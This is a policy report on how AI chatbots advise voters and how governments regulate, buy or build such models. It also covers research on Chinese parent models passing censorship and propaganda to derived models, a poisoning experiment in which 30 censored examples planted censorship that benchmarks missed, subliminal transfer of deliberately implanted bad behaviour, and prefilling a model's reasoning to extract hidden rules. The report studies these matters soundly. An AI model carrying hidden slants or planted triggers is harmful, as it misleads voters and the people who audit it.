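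The compliance plans were not due until 16 August, seven weeks before the vote on 4 October. *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reported that eleven platforms had filed. Of the six companies that prosecutors wrote to, OpenAI, Google and X had filed. The other three may have had too few Brazilian users to need a plan. *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026* (Souza, 2026) reported that OpenAI listed safeguards against favouring candidates, but warned that these could not guarantee error-free answers because of the nature of AI models. On 14 September the court was still reviewing the plans.

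Officials and researchers disagreed about how well the chatbots behaved. On 2 September, the court's disinformation unit told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to suggest candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) described this assessment as too generous, citing a new study of eight chatbots. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) described an analysis of 18,360 answers that also found AI tools suggesting candidates.

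The Brazilian institution FGV found that chatbots avoided recommending a candidate but differed in how they presented the options. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reported just before the vote that the chatbots named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first. The order may reflect the polls or Lula's position as sitting president, and Caparroz says it is not a sign of political preference. But the ban forbids companies from prioritising candidates for any reason.

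These findings can all be correct. A chatbot may refuse to recommend a candidate when asked directly but still suggest one after the voter describes her views, as happened in Hungary. Whether a list in poll order counts as a recommendation depends on how one reads the ban. Evidence from before the vote shows no enforcement beyond meetings, plans and letters.

### What European law covers

The EU does not ban chatbots from giving voting advice. Its AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include those intended for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or the way people vote. Their developers must manage risks, check training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, regardless of nationality.

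A general chatbot probably falls outside this category. Under the Act, a system's purpose depends on what the developer says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as a way to influence votes. But anyone who gives a general model a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties. The Act might therefore cover a Dutch start-up that built an AI voting aid on one of OpenAI's models, but not ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT has far more users. The start-up could argue that it wants to inform voters, not influence them.

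Nobody has had to test that argument, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They won't be in force for France's presidential election in spring 2027.

The AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models fit ChatGPT and Gemini better, because they don't depend on what the developer says the product is for. Simon explains that developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce foreseeable harm, including harm to democratic processes. But developers do most of the assessing themselves, and the Act sets no standard of accuracy or balance for voting advice.

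The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and undergo independent audits. Simon points out that chatbots don't clearly count as search engines, because they write a personal answer instead of just helping users find pages. AI features are easier to regulate when they are part of a service the Act already covers. Google's AI summaries appear in Google Search and Grok is built into X, and the European Commission has designated both Google Search and X as very large services. Simon wants regulators to close the gap between the two laws with specific safeguards for any AI system that can influence how people vote.

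The EU's regulation on political advertising matters mainly when someone pays to place a message in a chatbot. Erikson notes that OpenAI has been testing adverts in ChatGPT, so this could become important. The regulation requires political adverts to include information about who paid for them and how they were targeted. In the three months before a vote, it also bars most sponsors from outside the EU, making it one of the few rules here that depend on nationality. Major platforms responded by banning political adverts in the EU. The regulation doesn't cover an unpaid answer that happens to favour a party, because it isn't an advert.

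### What governments may buy

A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator because it can choose another supplier. Its purchasing rules may depend on the developer's nationality, what the model says, who can see the information users enter, or who can change the model or restrict its use.

#### The American rules on bias

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, makes federal purchases of language models depend on how the models behave. Agencies may buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to exclude. However, it forbids only partisan judgements that developers build in intentionally, and it allows even those if the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can meet that last condition by disclosing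 its system prompt, specifications or test results.

The order's neutrality rule would therefore clearly prohibit a secret instruction to favour a party but allow an unintended political lean, which is the kind researchers have mostly measured. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents about their models. Neither the order nor this guidance requires a vendor to show that its model treats Dutch or Brazilian parties fairly.

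In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a standard AI clause that combined all four tests. Contractors would have to use American AI systems, keep government data out of model training, follow the neutrality principles, and let the government use the system for any lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's policies.

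#### Restrictions on Chinese models

American restrictions on Chinese models mostly depend on where a model was developed, though politicians usually justify them on data security grounds. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia soon did the same. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions. It would exclude a Chinese model even if the model's answers were perfectly balanced.

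Other governments have acted mainly to protect their data. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems in early 2025, and the Czech Republic followed that July. They feared that officials would type confidential information into a service whose operator has to obey Chinese law. An agency can largely avoid that risk by downloading the model and running it on its own computers, but any political leaning in the model would remain.

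European governments also want to reduce their dependence on American suppliers. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, from October 2025, encourages public bodies to "buy European", especially open-source AI. This preference is based on concern about dependence and doesn't require the European product to be less biased than the American one.

#### When the developer is domestic

The clearest test of control is a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld that decision two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation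 Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

This resembles the republican argument about dependence, with the Pentagon as the dependent party. If an American developer's power over its model can endanger the American government, other governments have at least as much reason to worry about that power. But the case concerned military use, not elections. It also shows how a government can use a test of control against a company it is quarrelling with. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

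| Purchasing rule | Test | Would it catch a political leaning? |
|---|---|---|
| US order on ideological bias | Behaviour | Only an intentional and hidden one |
| Proposed US contract clause | All four | Much the same, plus any leaning in a foreign model |
| US bans and bills on Chinese models | Origin | Only if the model is Chinese |
| Australian, Taiwanese and Czech limits on DeepSeek | Data security | Only in DeepSeek's products |
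| The EU's "buy European" policy | Origin | No |
| The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Control | No |

### Why purchasing rules mostly miss voters

Purchasing rules cover what officials use at work, but voters mostly use consumer chatbots on their own phones. An Australian civil servant who can't open DeepSeek in the office can still use it at home to ask about political parties. Dutch voters would keep using ChatGPT even if every government in Europe stopped buying American AI.

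Data protection law has had a more direct effect on consumers. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The authority acted because of how the company handled personal data, so an app with a strong political leaning but good privacy protection would not have faced that kind of order.

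Purchasing rules can still affect voters indirectly, since a developer that retunes its model for a government may sell the same version to everyone. They also apply when a public body offers a chatbot to citizens. In September 2026, Brazil's electoral court launched an AI assistant that answers questions about voting, absence and election rules, according to Agência Brasil's *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições* (2026). An authority that buys such a tool could ask for tests in the local language, access to the system prompt and notice before every update. Those terms would protect voters better than a rule about the supplier's nationality, because they would also reveal a domestic supplier's mistakes.

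### What bans, audits and disclosure would catch

Governments that want to protect voters could ban models from certain countries, require independent audits, or make operators disclose the parent model behind a chatbot. The table compares the three, using a ban on Chinese models as the example of the first.

| Problem | Ban on Chinese models | Independent audit | Disclosure of the parent model |
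|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing orders a change to DeepSeek's app | Yes | Probably, if repeated often | No |
| A domestic chatbot runs on a Chinese model without saying so | Only if the ban covers derived models and someone finds out | Would find a leaning, but perhaps not its source | Yes |
| An American owner secretly tunes a chatbot to favour a party | No | Probably, if repeated after updates | No |
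| American, Chinese and French models share a leaning | No | Yes, once someone defines neutral | No |
| A chatbot leaves out a new party | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot repeats planted Russian claims | No | Sometimes | No |

A ban on Chinese models would be the best protection against an order from Beijing. It would also remove any hidden triggers in those models, which audits might miss. But it would not cover American chatbots, the ones nearly all British and Dutch voters use. A ban on all foreign models would cover ChatGPT, but in most countries it would take away the chatbots people use. It would also be hard to reconcile with the right to receive information from abroad, and voters might switch to a domestic product with the same political leaning.

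Disclosing the parent model takes little effort. It would help most with products like NurAI, the Malaysian chatbot built on a DeepSeek model, and would give voters no new information about ChatGPT. Voters may not learn much from a label that says "based on Qwen", but a researcher who knew that Qwen had problems with questions about Taiwan would know which chatbots to test. A disclosure rule would have to override licences that let companies build on a model without naming it. It would also need to cover distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's answers.

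Audits could catch the widest range of problems because auditors examine the models' answers directly. Erikson would require companies to adopt internal policies on voting advice and have independent auditors check both the policies and the advice. A politically independent agency could oversee this, or governments could give universities and civil society groups money and access to data. Companies could also hire their own auditors, as under the Digital Services Act, though an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Erikson expects few voters to read the results but thinks news coverage would push companies to improve.

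Outsiders can do part of this work without anyone's permission. The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots with invented voters. ITS Rio now collects chatbots' answers every day about Brazil's presidential race and the contests for governor in all 26 states and the Federal District. It offers the archive to researchers and journalists, who could use it to check whether a chatbot's answers changed suddenly during the campaign. But the institute collects the answers through the companies' services for software developers, and those answers don't always match what voters see in the apps.

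To explain a sudden change, an auditor would usually need inside access to system prompts, training instructions and records of who altered them. Brazil's order handles this usefully by dividing each plan into a public part and a confidential part that only designated court staff can read. Deciding what an auditor should count as a failure is harder. Leaving a major party out of an answer is obviously a failure, but judging a slight tilt towards the Greens requires a definition of neutrality, and a government that writes the definition could choose one that suits the governing parties.

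Brazil's ban avoids part of that problem, since an auditor doesn't need a theory of fairness to see that a chatbot has told someone how to vote. But it also deprives some voters of advice they could use. Erikson objects that the ban ignores chatbots' ability to engage people at their own level of interest and knowledge. Her objection is weaker in countries where voters already use matching tools like StemWijzer.

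## National models and models built on foreign ones

A government can pay for its own model instead of regulating foreign chatbots. Whether that removes a foreign leaning depends partly on what the developers start with. They can train a model from scratch and choose all its training text, or they can download a foreign open-weight model and train it further. People call both kinds "sovereign". *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no accepted definition of the term and adopted one that includes models built on foreign ones.

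### Starting from scratch or from a parent model

Switzerland's Apertus was trained from scratch, not built on another model. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which also gave the project a grant, according to the technical report, *Apertus* (2025). The larger of its two main versions has 70 billion weights. The training data covers more than 1,000 languages, according to the project's website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*. The developers have published the weights, the training data and the principles behind the post-training, so outsiders can check what went into the model.

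People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but weaknesses on important tasks made it hard for the model to compete, according to Ibrahim's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). Downloads don't show how many voters use it. One known use is in the canton of Ticino, where a retrained version does in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. The developers have also lacked the steady feedback that a company with a popular chatbot gets from its users. In September 2026 they arranged for users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton, to give them voluntary feedback, Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports.

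Building on a parent model is far cheaper than training a replacement from scratch. The Japanese government gave Abeja about $647,000 in grants, whereas Abiri and Towfigh put the cost of training from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Colville and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen models are the most popular parents and were the basis for 39% of the retrained models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) explain in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* that Japanese firms like Qwen because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use.

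| Model | Developer | Parent model | Political or election test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | None | None found |
| HyperClovaX | Naver, a South Korean company | None | None found; one test of knowledge about Korea |
| Nordic-Llama3 | AI Sweden, a national research centre | Meta's Llama 3 | None found; one test of knowledge about Norway |
| Qwen-SEA-LION v4 | AI Singapore, with government backing | Alibaba's Qwen3 | Questions about China |
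| ABEJA-Qwen2.5 | Abeja, a Japanese company with state grants | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Questions about China |
| K2-Think | A university in the United Arab Emirates | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Questions about the Emirates' human rights record |

### How well home-built models know their own country

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips these projects need, told governments in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture". Chae and colleagues tested whether such models answer questions about their own countries better than other models do. They put 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language to ten models, five times each. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. For example, one question was about which of four festivals was not among the main holidays of Korea's Joseon dynasty.

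| Country | Home-built model | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Alibaba's Qwen2 (72 billion weights) | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| France | Mistral (123 billion) | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thailand | Typhoon, built on Llama 3 (8 billion) | 45.8% | 72.7% |

China was the only country where the home-built model scored highest. South Korea's HyperClovaX still beat the French and Chinese models on Korean questions by about 15 points, so training mostly on Korean text seems to have helped. On the Norwegian questions, AI Sweden's Nordic model scored far below GPT-4o, Mistral and Qwen2, although it was designed for Nordic languages.

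The Thai and Nordic models were small, so their scores may reflect their size more than their origin. All these models are also old now. And answering questions about a country's festivals is different from identifying the parties on its ballot, which ChatGPT failed to do for Hungarian voters. But the results make it risky to assume that a model built in a country will answer questions about it more accurately than an American one.

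### What a Chinese parent passes on

It is easiest to check whether a retrained model keeps the original model's leaning when the original is Chinese, because Beijing's positions are well known. In a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville and colleagues found that none of ten companies' models were completely free of official Chinese messaging, or "information guidance".

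The researchers asked about subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and China's international reputation, starting a new conversation for each question. If they doubted the first answer, they asked three times. They then assessed the answers qualitatively, looking for what they call hard and soft propaganda. Hard propaganda is short and repeats official slogans, for example that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times". Soft propaganda looks like an ordinary chatbot answer but plays down criticism or treats it as a matter of opinion. For most models, the researchers avoided the companies' own websites because extra filters there could have changed the answers.

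This is a reasonable way to find out whether a leaning exists, but it doesn't measure how often a user would encounter it. A single guided answer is enough to stop a model being "completely free", so a model that gives one such answer counts the same as one that repeats slogans constantly. Recognising soft propaganda also takes judgement, since an answer that lists China's achievements first may just be a bland summary.

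One of the researchers' techniques provides weaker evidence than it appears to. To reveal Qwen3's hidden rules, they wrote the opening of its reasoning, including the words "I need to remember my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China", and the model continued with a list of instructions to be positive. A model's basic skill is continuing text plausibly, so Qwen3 might have produced such a list even if those instructions were never in its training.

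#### NurAI and the Japanese models

NurAI is the study's most detailed example of a derived model. Zetrix, its Malaysian maker, added material from Islamic scholars to DeepSeek's V3 and presents the result as an alternative to both Western and Chinese models. NurAI gave a balanced answer when the researchers asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", but when they mistyped "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. The researchers think that typing errors and questions in Chinese can make a derived model revert to its parent's original training. That is plausible, but chatbots' answers vary at random, and a few repetitions can't rule out random variation as the cause.

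NurAI's answers in Malay and Indonesian about China's reputation were entirely positive. Asked in Malay whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, it answered that "we should not label or punish individuals hastily". Some of the slant may have come from its sources instead of the Chinese model it was built on. In answers about China's human rights record, the only sources the researchers could see were two Indonesian newspapers that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media. A Malaysian chatbot not built on a Chinese model could have used the same articles.

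NurAI repeated the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang. This could matter in Malaysian politics, because Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy in support of the Uyghurs, and Malaysian governments have tried to avoid angering either Beijing or the public. But the researchers didn't ask NurAI about Malaysian parties, so any effect on an election is speculative.

Abeja's model showed similar traces in Japanese. When asked about Xinjiang, it briefly listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials, and one answer included the words "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". Japan controls the Senkaku Islands, which China claims and calls the Diaoyu. When a question used only the Japanese name, the model's answer acknowledged Japan's presence there, but when the researchers added the Chinese name, the answer described the islands as Chinese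 territory. The Singaporean model built on Qwen3 also repeated propaganda in some languages but not others.

Ito and Takaguchi counted answers, so their results are easier to compare across models. They took 300 questions from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help companies meet the government's safety rules. One question was how to use social media to attack the Communist Party's historical image. They put the questions, in Chinese, to 17 Chinese models, four Japanese models built on Qwen and four of Meta's Llama models. They then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "as an AI language model".

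The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions, the Japanese ones on 11.7% and the Llama models on 5.8%. The four Japanese models varied widely. Two never refused or hedged, one did so on 11% of questions and the last on 35.7%. All four had been trained further on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why this removed the refusals in only two of them.

Models can refuse questions for reasons other than Chinese rules. One Llama model refused or hedged on 21.3% of the questions, a higher share than for three of the four Japanese models, while one Chinese model never did. Many of the questions were requests for help spreading lies, which an American company might also train a model to decline. The wording of some answers is better evidence of Chinese rules. One Japanese model's answer was that promoting the division of the country violates the constitution of the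 People's Republic of China, and a Japanese company has no obvious reason to train a model to give that answer.

Asking in Chinese probably brought out more of the parent model's leaning than a Japanese voter would see. In a separate test of DeepSeek's R1, *R1dacted* (2025) translated 10,030 questions that the model had censored in English. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

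Companies have registered some of the models on Ito and Takaguchi's list as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research body. The developers are Japanese, but the models are built on Chinese ones. An official who bought one to avoid foreign influence would have to know about the Chinese parent model to see the problem.

### Why distillation can give a different result

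A study by CTGT, a San Francisco company, seems to contradict these findings. CTGT trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS on answers from DeepSeek's V4 Flash and found that the Chinese model's censorship did not carry over, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. V4 Flash produced the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model trained on its answers produced the opposite claim.

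CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. For example, it paired the famine of China's Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the 1930s. The pairing separates reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss anything grim. Four models from different American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched a sample of human scores. On the main political pairs, the Chinese teacher model had a gap of 45 points between the two subjects. Every model trained on its answers stayed within one point of the American model it started from. Cyril Gorlla, the company's founder, posted these figures on a technology forum as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*.

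The result is narrower than the headline. All the training answers were about finance, and none touched on subjects sensitive in China. One reader objected that nobody should expect a model to learn censorship from finance problems. Gorlla replied that he had expected the result too, but that companies usually distil for narrow tasks like this one and needed data. The study also covers only one Chinese teacher model and one American starting model.

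CTGT has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells distilled models to banks and other regulated firms, which Albergotti reports are nervous about any model derived from a Chinese one. CTGT's current models don't use Chinese ones, but if customers and officials became less worried about them, it could get training answers more cheaply. However, the company published its prompts and code, so sceptics can repeat the test.

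The two kinds of study differ mainly in which weights the new model starts with. A retrained model starts with its parent's weights, including whatever makes the parent repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan. Further training on Japanese web pages improves its Japanese but may do little to change that position. In distillation, the student can start with its own weights and learn only from the teacher's answers. CTGT's student started as an American model and learned from answers about finance, which included no examples of how to avoid a question about Tiananmen Square.

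If the teacher's answers do include sensitive subjects, a student can learn censorship quickly. *R1dacted* describes an experiment that added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to about 1,000 ordinary training examples. The student then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more answers on other sensitive subjects. Its maths and science scores barely fell, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the censorship.

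DeepSeek's own distilled models show that a model trained on another's answers need not inherit its censorship. The company used about 800,000 answers from R1 to train six smaller models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama. These models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. But that count covers only refusals and stock replies, so it would miss a subtler slant. Colville and colleagues found such a slant in most of the models they tested from Bespoke Labs, a Californian start-up that had used both Qwen and DeepSeek. The slant could have come from Qwen's weights, even if DeepSeek's answers taught the models nothing about China.

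A less obvious danger is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated material. In the standard example, researchers tell a teacher to be obsessed with cats but have it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered two teachers to behave badly and found that some of the behaviour passed to students trained only on harmless data.

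This probably doesn't undermine CTGT's result, because the effect is expected mainly when teacher and student share the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) goes further and attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can strengthen a different trait in the student, sometimes more than it strengthens the original one. A test only for censorship could miss such a change. The riskiest case is a Chinese teacher and a student from the same model family, and CTGT has not yet tested a student whose base model is Chinese.

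#### Removing a leaning on purpose

A developer who knows which topics a model censors can remove much of the censorship. The American company Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them. The new version, R1-1776, censored none of the 10,030 questions in *R1dacted*. *R1dacted* also found a way to make the original R1 answer most of these questions. When GPT-4.1 compared those answers with R1-1776's, it judged R1-1776's more accurate only 42% of the time. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described a Chinese dissident as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

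Few developers will take this much trouble. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* points out that many engineers lack the expertise or don't know that a leaning may remain. Colville and colleagues want the EU to use its publicly funded computing centres to retrain Chinese models thoroughly and share the results. That could be cheaper than building a new model for each country, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a balanced answer about Taiwan.

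The same reasoning applies to models built on American ones. A Thai or Swedish model built on Llama probably keeps some of Llama's assumptions, but researchers have paid much less attention to this. American models have no official list of talking points to search for, so an inherited leaning would be harder to recognise.

### Whether a national model advises voters better

There seems to be no published test of whether a national model gives voters better or more balanced advice than a foreign one. In the Dutch test, France's Mistral didn't clearly avoid the American chatbots' errors, but it was also foreign to Dutch voters. The closest evidence is Kamińska and Klynina's small test of models adapted for Ukrainian, but that test concerned a war rather than the choice of a party.

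Someone could run a Swiss test quickly by giving Apertus the questionnaire and referendums that Barmettler used. Apertus would have little room to do better than GPT-5.4, which agreed with the Swiss public on 47 of 48 referendums when Barmettler asked it in German to vote on them, though it may have learned the results in training. Apertus might have an advantage in Romansh, because its developers worked with Lia Rumantscha, the organisation that promotes the language. Mistral's answers in Romansh were very different from its German ones. To test advice on parties, someone could repeat the German study by Atkinson and Saproza with a national and a foreign model.

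Any difference between national and foreign models may be small, since both would probably learn from much the same web archives. Apertus's developers leave out websites that have opted out of AI training. Li and colleagues found that independent public broadcasters opt out more than government-controlled outlets do, so a developer that respects publishers' wishes could end up training its model on less journalism from independent outlets.

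A national developer's best advantage may be that its staff would notice sooner if their chatbot left out a major new party. But this only helps if the developer runs a chatbot that voters use and that has up-to-date information, and Apertus is mostly a model for other developers to build on.

### When the government's own leaning gets in

China is the clearest case of a government shaping its own country's models. Colville and colleagues report that the Chinese models Doubao, Ernie and Qwen now block answers about events such as ongoing protests. They also found that DeepSeek's answers moved closer to official positions after government offices adopted its models.

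Companies can feel pressure to control what their models say even without a direct order. In October 2023 a model from the Chinese firm iFlytek described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded", and the company's share price fell by nearly 10%, according to Ito and Takaguchi.

Outside China, the documented cases are fewer and harder to interpret. K2-Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates, gave the facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when answering in English, but its Arabic answers described the same information as unreliable and stressed the government's denials. In early 2025, models that Indian companies had built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. The Indian case is the most closely related to elections, since a voter might well ask about that record before deciding whether to support Modi's party.

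NurAI's answers also changed with the language of the question. When the researchers asked in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's position on gay and transgender rights, the answer was about the suffering of those communities, but the answers in Malay and Indonesian urged gay and transgender people to "turn towards Allah" and reform. When the researchers asked who owned territory that China, Malaysia and Indonesia all claim, the country NurAI named depended on the language.

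Colville and colleagues see these cases as governments using Chinese technology to control information at home. They tested what the models answered, but found no order from a ministry in Abu Dhabi, Delhi or Kuala Lumpur. Indian companies may have avoided questions about Modi out of caution. Zetrix openly advertises a chatbot that follows Islamic law, so its customers would expect conservative answers. K2-Think's Arabic answer could have come from state media in the training text, the explanation that Waight and colleagues favour for similar patterns in American models.

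Publishing everything about a model offers some protection against hidden political changes. If a Swiss minister pressed Apertus's developers to favour a party, the developers would have to change the published training data or principles, or risk someone discovering that the published data and methods no longer produced the same model. A similar change would be much harder to spot in most of the Japanese models, because the companies disclose little about how they retrained the Chinese models they started from. But a Swiss voter could get the same protection from a foreign model that was equally open. Publishing everything about a model also doesn't reveal how others use it, and an operator who puts Apertus into a chatbot can still add a system prompt that nobody outside the company sees.
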